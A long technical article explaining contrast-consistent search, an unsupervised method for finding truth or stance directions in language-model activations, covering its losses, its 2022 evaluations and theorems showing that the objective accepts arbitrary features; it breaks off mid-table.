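# Finding stance directions in language models without labels: contrast-consistent search and its successors

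## Background: reading an opinion from a model's activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) extracts yes-or-no judgements from a language model's internal computations without using any correct answers to learn from. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it for questions with a well-defined answer, such as whether cats are mammals. But it only needs two answers that exclude each other, such as "Agree" and "Disagree", so it also runs on questions of opinion. There, no answer is correct, and it is much less obvious what the technique has found.

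A model asked whether it agrees or disagrees with the statement "The city should cap rents" may give either answer or decline to give one. Whether anything inside the model counts as an opinion about rent caps is a separate question that depends on what one can read from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of processing stages called layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how, in each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network processes each token's list. The model predicts the next word using only the last token's list in the last layer, so any information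 in the text that affects the prediction must reach that list.

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Some researchers apply the same principle to the shorter lists that individual attention heads produce inside a layer.

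An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. The projection of the activation onto the direction is a single number, calculated by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching entry of the vector and adding up the products. Many researchers suspect that models encode important concepts along such directions, so that the projection rises and falls with the concept. Sentiment is a clear example. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures it across a range of tasks, with positive texts at one end and negative texts at the other.

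A two-dimensional example shows what a direction can and cannot reveal. Suppose an activation held only two numbers, so that we could plot each text as a point. We give the model the rent statement followed by "Agree", then the same statement followed by "Disagree", ignoring for now the effect of those two words themselves on the activation. The horizontal number tracks the answer's political camp, with left-wing answers on the left, and the vertical number tracks whether the answer is the side the model itself takes. The "Agree" text lands at (−3, 1) and the "Disagree" text at (3, −1). If we add a few hundred other policy statements, with the model taking the left-wing side on some and the right-wing side on others, the points cluster at the four corners of a wide, flat rectangle.

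These dots split cleanly in half along both the horizontal direction, which separates the answers by camp, and the vertical direction, which separates them by the model's own side. The horizontal gap is six units wide and the vertical gap only two, so a person who saw only the dots would notice the horizontal split first.

### Probes, with labels and without

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input while the model itself stays unchanged. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The usual linear probe computes

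p = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is the activation, θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training means choosing θ and b.

In supervised training, each text comes with a label, and the procedure adjusts θ and b to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three models to write statements in the name of each of 552 American politicians. They then trained probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a measure of ideology that political scientists compute from voting records. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the actual scores of politicians outside its training set. A more flexible, non-linear probe reached only 0.855, which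 is why Kim and colleagues think of ideology as lying along a direction.

In the graph-paper picture, training finds the horizontal direction if the dots are labelled by political camp and the vertical one if they are labelled by the model's own side. In real activation spaces, even a fixed set of good labels does not determine a unique direction, so "the direction for X" is a loose phrase. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of whether a model follows its operator's instruction or its user's, applied three standard labelled methods to the same activations and found three geometrically distinct directions, all of which separated the two classes. Tam found that the simplest method, subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other, could do far worse than a trained probe on the same layer.

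Unsupervised training uses no labels, only the activations and whatever structure the experimenter builds into the texts. CCS uses contrast pairs, two versions of one text that differ only in the answer at the end, and its training rewards a probe whose scores for the two versions are decisive and add up to one. The toy example shows why this might not be enough. Both directions give the two rent texts scores that add up to one, about 0.05 and 0.95 for the horizontal direction and about 0.73 and 0.27 for the vertical direction.

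### Why opinions invite a label-free method

Training a supervised probe on truth requires knowing which statements are true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is feasible in artificial settings, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, and much harder in realistic ones. Opinions, such as the rent statement, are the extreme case because they have no settled answer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" cannot be used in a test of accuracy for this reason, but add that we would like to know what a model thinks about them.

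Consistency is easier to check. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other, so a system that gave high probability to both would be incoherent. A researcher can make the same check on "Agree" and "Disagree" without taking a view on rents.

If people supply the labels instead, the labels reflect their views. If an annotator marks "Agree" as the reasonable answer on rent caps, the probe will learn that annotator's idea of what is reasonable. Less crude labels have a milder form of the same problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "political perspective" may refer to several concepts, each hard to pin down, and they settle on one measure of one axis of American politics. Tam labelled 190,491 tweets by the party of the member of Congress who posted them. Given one tweet from each party, a probe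 using the resulting direction would rank them correctly about 94 times in 100. But the probe learned to identify the author's party, and nothing in its training concerned the model's own preference between the parties.

A third source of labels is the model's own answers. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and forced each model to choose a side. For the three models whose activations they could access, they trained probes to distinguish requests that matched the model's choice from requests that opposed it. Ministral 14B follows a user's political lean almost perfectly when it gives advice, but the probe still identified the model's own side on public policy with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53.

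This is a good design and needs no annotator, but it ties the probe to answers the model has output at least once. If training had taught the model to give a false or evasive answer to the forced choice too, the probe would be trained on that answer. A label-free method is meant to avoid this problem, which matters to people who distrust models' outputs on political subjects. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, looks inside models because their responses and internal states may not match.

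Moving from facts to opinions adds a difficulty, though, because a statement like "cats are mammals" is either true or false, whereas a model may have no view on rent caps. When Pradhan and colleagues made models choose a side on public policy questions, one model, Claude Sonnet 5, took a strong position on only 4% of them. A probe returns a score for every text it receives, including texts on subjects where the model has no view.

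### Four things "the model's opinion" can mean

In the plainest sense, a model's opinion is the answer it gives when asked. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the American polling organisation Pew Research. They used the probability the model assigned to each answer option, rather than a written answer, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one. A model that gave "Agree" a probability of 0.30 on the rent statement, and "Disagree" 0.10, would count as 75% in agreement. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "LM opinions" for brevity and do not think that models have opinions of their own. In their view, models reflect the opinions of the people who helped to make them.

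A single answer is thin evidence of a model's opinion, since it can change with the wording of the question, so one may prefer to define the opinion as the pattern in the model's outputs across many ways of asking. This is in line with dispositionalism in philosophy, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarises as the view that to believe something is to have suitable dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying probability judgement from a large number of its responses, then checked how much of the resulting predictive power one direct question could recover. One question recovered over 90% for the best models and a good deal less for weak ones. Those judgements were about how likely an event was. On contested policy, a single answer and the wider pattern can differ even in recent models. Sonnet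 5 and another model, Muse Glimmer 30B, both declined to reach a verdict in about 88% of their replies to users who described a policy question and their own leaning. Under the forced choice, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the same questions, compared with 4% for Sonnet.

People who want to look behind a model's answers usually use "stance" in a different sense, to mean something the model represents internally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts this representationalist idea of belief with the dispositionalist one. In Herrmann and Levinstein's account of how a model represents truth, the model must internally tag a sentence as true or false and use that tag, with other information, to work out what to output. By analogy, a stance on rent caps would be an internal marker of agreement that influences what the model writes. A stance direction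 is a direction in activation space, and we treat the projection of the model's activations onto it as that marker.

The requirement that the model use the information addresses what Chalmers records as the standard objection to probes. Correlations are easy to find, so a probe may detect information that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. Altering the activation along the direction and seeing the output change is better evidence of use.

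A model's internal states and outputs can diverge on matters of fact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model almost always gave the character's identity as its own. But the training raised the truth-probe scores of false claims from the character's era by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score of a false statement and 1 the average score of a true one. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand and allow that the probe may track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text. This problem is worse for opinions, because there are no known truths against which to calibrate the scale.

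Finally, a model may represent what some other person or group thinks. This is to be expected, because models train on text written by people with their own beliefs and desires. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) starts from this fact to examine whether models represent those people's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found such representations in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is not looking. Noor would then judge "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" to be true, while an all-knowing observer would judge it false. Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for the two points of view on the same activations. The probes could predict the observer's view from many attention heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads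 did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing observer's view as the model's own, which is natural for a story about milk. There is no such observer for rent caps, but a capable model has probably learned what tenants, landlords, economists and two political parties each tend to say about them. Each of those views assigns opposite values to "Agree" and "Disagree", as the model's own stance would if it had one. Herrmann and Levinstein make the point more generally with the property "believed by most Westerners", which passes tests of coherence but is not the model's belief.

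The different meanings need not conflict. A model might answer "Disagree" to the rent statement, lean the same way under most rewordings, carry an internal marker of disagreement, and represent landlords as disagreeing too. The interesting case is when these differ and a researcher uses the model's activations to attribute a hidden opinion to it, meaning a stance that its outputs do not express. Can consistency between paired statements identify a stance that the model itself represents, or would the model's answer when asked, its habits across many wordings, and its representation of someone else's view fit that consistency equally well?

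## How contrast-consistent search works and what its first tests showed

CCS trains on questions that each have two possible answers. In the original tests, Burns and colleagues usually used 600 questions from a single dataset, each worded in about nine ways.

### Preparing the activations

Contrast-consistent search first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that ask the same question but end with opposite answers. For the film review "I loved this movie.", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". For the statement about rent caps, the two endings would be "Agree" and "Disagree".

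The model then processes both texts, and the experimenter records its activation at the last token of each, written x⁺ for the "Agree" text and x⁻ for the "Disagree" text. The last token ends the answer, so its activation can combine information about the statement and the answer. Burns and colleagues took activations from the last layer by default, although middle layers worked better in two of their models, T5 and UnifiedQA.

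The two activations differ partly for an uninteresting reason, which is that the texts end in different words. A probe that merely detected the word "Agree" would give every pair scores that add up to one. CCS therefore centres the activations. It computes the average μ⁺ of all the "Agree" activations and the average μ⁻ of all the "Disagree" activations, and subtracts each average from its own group:

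z⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺

z⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

Both groups now have an average of zero in every direction, which removes the average effect of the final word. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but consider that step less essential.

Centring causes a problem when one answer is right much more often than the other. Suppose a model agrees with eight statements out of ten, and along some direction the answer it favours always sits at +1 and the answer it rejects at −1. The "Agree" texts then average 0.6 and the "Disagree" texts −0.6. Subtracting those averages shrinks the gap between the two answers from 2 to 0.8 for the eight statements the model agrees with, and widens it to 3.2 for the other two. If the model agreed with all ten, the gap would vanish and the probe could fit only noise.

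*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument for true and false answers, noting that Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, which requires labels. In its experiments, accuracy dropped considerably once the split reached 20 to 80 on film reviews and 10 to 90 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, list balanced training sets among the reasons why published results may be too optimistic. Balancing is a particular problem for opinions, because researchers would need to know the model's stance on each statement before they could balance the set by stance.

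### Training the probe

The probe has the usual linear form, applied to the centred activations:

p(z) = σ(θ · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Write p⁺ for the score of the "Agree" text and p⁻ for the score of the "Disagree" text. Training looks for values of θ and b that keep two penalties small. The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to one:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

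On its own, this loss has a trivial solution, a probe that gives every text a score of 0.5. The confidence loss rules that out, because it is small only when at least one of the two scores is near zero:

L_confidence = (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

This loss has a trivial solution too, a probe that gives every text a score of zero, but such a probe has a high consistency loss. CCS minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all n pairs:

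L_CCS = (1/n) Σ (L_consistency + L_confidence)

Suppose a probe gives the "Agree" text 0.9 and the "Disagree" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Other pairs of scores fare worse, apart from the ideal one:

| Score for "Agree" | Score for "Disagree" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
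| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues set θ to a random direction of length one, then make 1,000 passes over the data, adjusting θ and b in small steps that reduce the loss. They do this from ten different starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same thing, so CCS averages them:

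p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the result is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85. A result above 0.5 counts as one answer and a result below 0.5 as the other.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, advise against treating CCS scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.85 does not mean 85% agreement. They trained probes on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, and its decoder, which writes the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the encoder probe's scores looked much more confident than the decoder probe's, but the encoder probe was right 52% of the time and the decoder probe 98%.

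Fry and colleagues also show that the final answer depends on less than the formulas suggest. The average p̃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always rises with its input, that happens exactly when

θ · (z⁺ − z⁻) > 0

The constant b cancels, as does everything the two activations have in common, so once training has fixed θ, only the difference between the activations matters.

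### Which end means "agree"

The objective does not determine which end of the direction stands for agreement. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every score p into 1 − p. The scores 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the final score drops from 0.85 to 0.15, so the same pair now counts as disagreement. The consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the two scores now add up to 0.9 instead of 1.1. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, use a symmetric confidence loss from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), which ensures that reversing a probe's signs never changes its loss.

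To evaluate CCS despite this sign ambiguity, Burns and colleagues computed its accuracy on each test set under both labellings and reported the higher figure. They state in the paper that they did this for simplicity. However, this procedure uses the correct answers at the last step, and it means CCS can never score below 50%. A later review of the paper, posted beneath Collin Burns's companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, criticises the evaluation for both reasons.

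The size of this advantage depends on the baseline. Coin flips on a test set of 400 questions would average about 52% if one always reported the better of the two labellings, so luck adds only about two points. Fry and colleagues found that random directions in activation space averaged 64% across four models and five datasets, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels. A good part of CCS's accuracy is therefore available from the centred pairs before any training, provided that someone who knows the answers picks the sign.

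Later work still uses labels to choose the direction's sign. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better of the two directions in the best layer, and Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that better ranks true statements above false ones. Opinions have no correct answers with which to make this choice. Researchers could instead choose the sign that best matches the model's stated answers, but then the probe could not show that those answers are mostly the reverse of what the model holds.

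Burns and colleagues propose a way to tell, without labels, which end of the direction means "true". It requires a model that can handle statements joined by "and". Suppose the probe puts statements A and B at opposite ends. If the direction tracks truth, one statement is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false, and the end where it lands is the false end. They describe this method in an appendix and did not use it in their tests. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

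The proposal requires a probe that works on compound statements. *CCS on compound sentences* trained probes on simple statements and tested them on compound ones, using activations from Llama 3 70B. The probes were right on 75% of statements joined by "and" and 61% of those joined by "or", while random directions reached 57% and 55%. The 25% error rate on "and" statements would be tolerable for this purpose, because the sign is a single choice and one could make it by majority vote over hundreds of such statements, as long as the errors aren't all biased the same way.

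For opinions, the trick could establish which end of a direction means agreement, but not whether the agreement is the model's or someone else's. A model that supports rent caps and opposes a new motorway should disagree with "Rents should be capped and the motorway should be built", but so should a tenants' association with the same two views.

### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that does away with both losses. For each pair, it takes the difference between the centred activations, c = z⁺ − z⁻. It then finds the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction w of length one that makes

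Σ (w · c)²

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all the pairs. A pair gets one answer if w · c is above zero and the other if it is below. The sign is ambiguous here too, because w and −w give the same sum.

CCS and this variant both classify a pair by the sign of a projected difference and differ only in how they choose the direction. In the 2022 tests, the variant's average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

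The variant assumes that truth should be the main difference between the activations of the two texts in a pair, because the texts are almost identical except that one is true and the other false. This is a strong assumption for opinions. In the two-dimensional rent example, each pair differs by six units on political camp and two on the model's own side, which adds 36 and 4 to their respective sums of squares. If the two features are unrelated across the statements, the top principal component is political camp.

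CCS also favours directions of high variance, although variance does not appear in its formulas. Both directions in the example have a consistency loss of zero. For vectors of length one, the confidence loss is about 0.002 for political camp and 0.07 for the model's own side, because a score can come close to zero only if the projection is large. Schouten and Bloem tested this effect on Llama-2-7b by training probes with one loss at a time. On Amazon product reviews, full CCS was 93% accurate, the confidence loss alone 94%, and the consistency loss alone 67%. The consistency loss alone still performed poorly when they blocked the trivial 0.5 solution by other means. They conclude that the confidence loss biases CCS towards directions of high variance, whether or not the intended feature lies along them.

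High variance is also a questionable sign of importance. Burns and colleagues point out that one could stretch or shrink a direction in activation space without changing the network's behaviour if later layers compensated. They therefore tried another variant that searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, whatever the scale, and it averaged 70.2%.

### The tests of 2022

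Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. All the models predate ChatGPT, and only GPT-J has the same basic design as Llama and similar chat models. The datasets covered film and product reviews, the topics of news and encyclopedia articles, story endings, common sense, and questions about whether one text implies or answers another.

Burns and colleagues mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot answering, in which the model is given the question without worked examples and its more probable answer counts as its reply. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so they calibrated the replies by moving the threshold until half fell on each side, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. To estimate an upper limit on accuracy, they also trained a probe on the same activations using the correct answers.

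| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the average) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five models, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot answering and the labelled ceiling, though T5 alone accounted for more than half of the gain. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answering. In the review beneath Burns's essay, the reviewer says a fairer baseline would significantly weaken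 the headline numbers but thinks the results generally hold up.

A probe could do well on one dataset by learning a pattern specific to it, such as which of two labels is more likely to be correct. To check, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% under transfer, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They suggest that models may have a representation related to truth that does not depend on the task. This inference is weaker if they chose the direction's sign separately for each test set, as their description of the evaluation implies. A direction that pointed towards the true answers in one dataset and the false answers in another would then count as a success in both.

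The test most relevant to hidden opinions used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put several questions with absurd answers before each real question. One answer claimed that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that a model would imitate these answers and get the real question wrong even if its activations still encoded the correct answer. The prompts had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

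Burns and colleagues caution that UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prefix was unlike its training inputs, rather than because it was imitating falsehoods, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. They did find some evidence of imitation. After the misleading prefix, many of the words to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability as a verdict on a film review were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. But a model can copy the format of earlier answers without suppressing a correct answer that it represents internally.

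The result also depends on which part of the model the activations come from. The 83.8% figure is for the encoder. With decoder activations, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the prefix, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. The prefix seems to have disrupted the decoder, which produces the answer, but left the encoder, which processes the question, largely intact. So activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't output, but nothing here suggests that the model was concealing it. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable set-up.

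Another experiment, this one without misleading text, tested whether CCS depends on the model's outputs being informative. It used a DeBERTa model trained only to fill in missing words and placed the label in the middle of the prompt, so the model's prediction at the last token should carry little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for calibrated zero-shot.

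### Reviews, where the right answer is an opinion

Two of the ten datasets, Amazon and IMDB, consist of reviews, and the "truth" in them is whether the reviewer liked the product or film. CCS was therefore recovering opinions in its first tests, but these were the reviewers' opinions, expressed in text the model had just read. A model can represent that a reviewer liked a film without having its own opinion of the film.

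Reviews also suited the method unusually well. Burns and colleagues speculate that Amazon reviews were a good training set for transfer because the activations for correct and incorrect answers differ more clearly on easy tasks. A similar political dataset would pair each newspaper column on rent caps with the question of whether the columnist supports them. CCS might well perform as well on those columns as on film reviews, and the direction it found would track the columnists' views.

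Burns and colleagues leave applying CCS to questions without clear-cut answers to future work. They also say the method can work only if the model is able to evaluate whether an input is true and actually does so when it processes the text. For CCS to find a stance direction, the model would have to work out whether it agrees with a statement whenever it reads one. A model that usually declines to take sides may not do this.

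In the companion essay, Burns lists several things the paper does not show, including that existing language models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense and that CCS can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns guesses that the models of the time represented, very roughly, "what a human would say is true" and nothing more. A probe for what a human would say still gives the right answer on whether cats are mammals, but its answer on rent caps depends on which human the model represents.

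## Mathematical results: why the objective accepts any two-valued feature

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent between a statement and its opposite. If so, a low loss would be good evidence that a probe had found truth or, on questions of opinion, a stance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues weakened this argument by proving two theorems in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The first shows that any yes-or-no property of the questions corresponds to a probe with the best possible loss. The second shows that one can turn any probe into any other classifier without changing its loss.

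### The first theorem: every property has a perfect probe

Any property that a question either has or lacks, however trivial, defines a feature h that is 1 for the questions that have it and 0 for the rest. For statements of opinion, h could be 1 when the statement contains an odd number of letters. "The city should cap rents" has 21 letters, so h = 1, and "The motorway should be built" has 24, so h = 0.

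Now define a probe that scores the two texts of each pair as follows:

p⁺ = h

p⁻ = 1 − h

Putting these scores into the two losses gives

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

L_confidence = (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0

The second line is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is zero. Neither loss can be negative, which means no probe does better. The probe's final score is

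p̃ = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

so it "agrees" with every statement that has an odd number of letters and "disagrees" with the others. A probe that reported the model's own stance on every statement would have exactly the same loss.

The theorem holds because CCS computes the loss for each pair separately. One text in each pair should score 1 and the other 0, but the choice in one pair doesn't constrain the choice in any other. Ten statements therefore allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, all with a loss of zero. One combination matches the model's stances, if it has any, and another matches the views of, for example, a tenants' association, but most don't match anyone's views.

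### The second theorem: any probe can become any classifier

A real probe never reaches a loss of zero, because σ only approaches 0 and 1. The second theorem is about whether, among these imperfect probes, a lower loss is a sign that the probe has found the right feature.

It uses the symmetric confidence loss. Under the original version, a probe that had to give every text the same score would have its lowest loss at 0.4, although nothing about the task favours 0.4 over 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues remove this bias by treating both ends alike:

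L_confidence = (min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻})²

The construction starts with any probe and any target classifier g that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. For each question where the probe's answer differs from g's, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. It leaves both scores unchanged for all other questions.

The consistency loss is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. After the replacement, that quantity is

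(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)

and its square is the same as before. The confidence loss is also unchanged, because the replacement only swaps the four numbers inside the brackets. But the final score p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, so the answer flips (except in an exact tie at 0.5). The new probe therefore gives the answers of g, at the old probe's loss.

This goes further than the sign ambiguity, which leaves only two candidates. Under the theorem, the answer on rent caps can flip while the answer on the motorway stays the same.

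### What a linear probe can express

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A probe that detects an odd number of letters might have to be a long list of questions and scores, while a linear probe has only one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. A defender of CCS could reply that linearity is the important constraint because it limits the search to properties that the model represents, and perhaps few of those are consistent.

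With a modest amount of training data, linearity imposes almost no limit. Suppose there are n training pairs and each activation contains d numbers. Choose any way of splitting the pairs into two groups, and let sᵢ be +1 for the pairs in one group and −1 for those in the other. We want a direction θ that satisfies

θ · zᵢ⁺ = sᵢc

θ · zᵢ⁻ = −sᵢc

for every pair i, where c is some positive number. With b = 0, the scores in each pair are then σ(c) and σ(−c), which add up to exactly one, so the consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss is σ(−c)², which is about 0.00004 for c = 5. Making θ longer increases c and shrinks the loss as far as one likes.

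These conditions are 2n linear equations in d unknowns, the entries of θ. Centring makes two of the equations redundant if the split is balanced. The centred "Agree" activations add up to zero, so the projections of the first n − 1 determine the last. It has the required value exactly when the sᵢ also add up to zero, which means that half the pairs are in each group. The same holds for the "Disagree" activations, which leaves 2n − 2 equations.

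Assume that the activations are in general position, meaning that there are no linear dependencies among them except the two that centring creates. The remaining equations then have a solution for every balanced split, provided that

2n − 2 ≤ d

Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so this result holds for up to 2,049 pairs. A training set of 600 pairs gives 1,198 equations with 4,096 unknowns. There are roughly 10¹⁷⁹ balanced splits of these pairs, and a linear probe can fit each one almost perfectly.

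Unbalanced splits are also possible if the projections can differ in size. For example, eight pairs can go in one group and two in the other if the "Agree" texts of the eight are at 1 and those of the two are at −4, with the corresponding "Disagree" texts at −1 and 4. The "Agree" projections and the "Disagree" projections each sum to zero, and lengthening θ again brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The only impossible split is one that puts every pair in the same group.

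By the same count, the consistency requirement restricts the probe very little. If we only wanted θ · (z⁺ − z⁻) to have the right sign for each pair, we would need n − 1 equations, which allows 4,097 pairs. Requiring the two scores to add up to one halves the number of pairs.

Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings of each question and centred each wording separately, so their 600 questions make 5,400 pairs and 10,782 equations. With 4,096 unknowns, that is far too many equations for the guarantee to hold. General position is also an idealisation. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so fitting an arbitrary split may require an extremely long θ that training never reaches.

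A probe can fit its training pairs without being able to classify new ones. If it has fitted a random split, it has learned no pattern, so its answers to new questions would match any given classifier only about half the time. Marks (2024) reports this kind of overfitting in a blog post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The experiment used 5,120-dimensional activations from LLaMA-2-13B on 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, with 80% for training. When Marks scrambled the model's weights and trained a probe on the truth labels, the probe was right less than half the time on the remaining statements. Marks suggests that it had learned accidents of the training set. If statements mentioning India happened to be true more often there, those in the test set would be false more often.

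CCS did better than this on new questions in 2022, so it was not fitting random splits. For opinions, one can instead compute the CCS loss on new pairs, which requires no labels. A probe that only memorised a split should have a high loss on them. But a probe that tracks political camp, or what landlords think, could do as well on the new pairs as on the old ones, because these are real patterns.

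A result from Burns and colleagues suggests that the loss does not single out the right pattern. They trained CCS on very small samples with a single wording and found that it often worked well, sometimes with only one contrast pair, though the results varied greatly between datasets. Nearly any direction that separates the two texts in a single pair can achieve a low loss, so the probes' success on new questions must depend on which of these directions training tends to reach.

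### Why salience decides

CCS favours high-variance directions because they give confident scores without a very long θ. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) connects this preference to the two losses with a short calculation.

Let X be the projection of the centred "Agree" activation onto some direction and Y the projection of the "Disagree" activation. Writing E for the average over all pairs, the variance of the difference is

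Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) − [E(X) − E(Y)]²

Centring makes E(X) and E(Y) zero, so the last term disappears. Laurito and colleagues call E(X²) + E(Y²) the confidence part, because it is large when the projections are far from zero. They call −2E(XY) the consistency part, because it is positive when the two projections tend to have opposite signs.

In the two-dimensional rent example, the two texts in each pair lie at 3 and −3 on political camp and at 1 and −1 on the model's own side, in either order. The table adds two more directions. The first tracks the statement's topic, with housing at 5 and transport at −5, so both texts in a pair have the same value. The second places each text at 5 or −5 independently of its partner.

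| Direction | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political camp | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| The model's own side | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic, shared by both texts | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Unrelated values in the two texts | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The topic cancels out, however strongly the activations vary with it. Political camp scores higher than the model's own side on both parts, although the two are equally consistent in the sense that the texts always lie at opposite points. The last direction has the highest variance and no consistency, so large variation can make up for a lack of consistency.

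The calculation is exact for the top principal component of the differences. It is only a guide for CCS, because the consistency loss depends on scores rather than raw projections and would be high for the last direction in the table.

The Amazon result that Schouten and Bloem obtained by training with one loss at a time is typical of their other datasets. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, five datasets on which full CCS works well, and 30 random starting points for each probe. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

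| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, 0.5 solution blocked |
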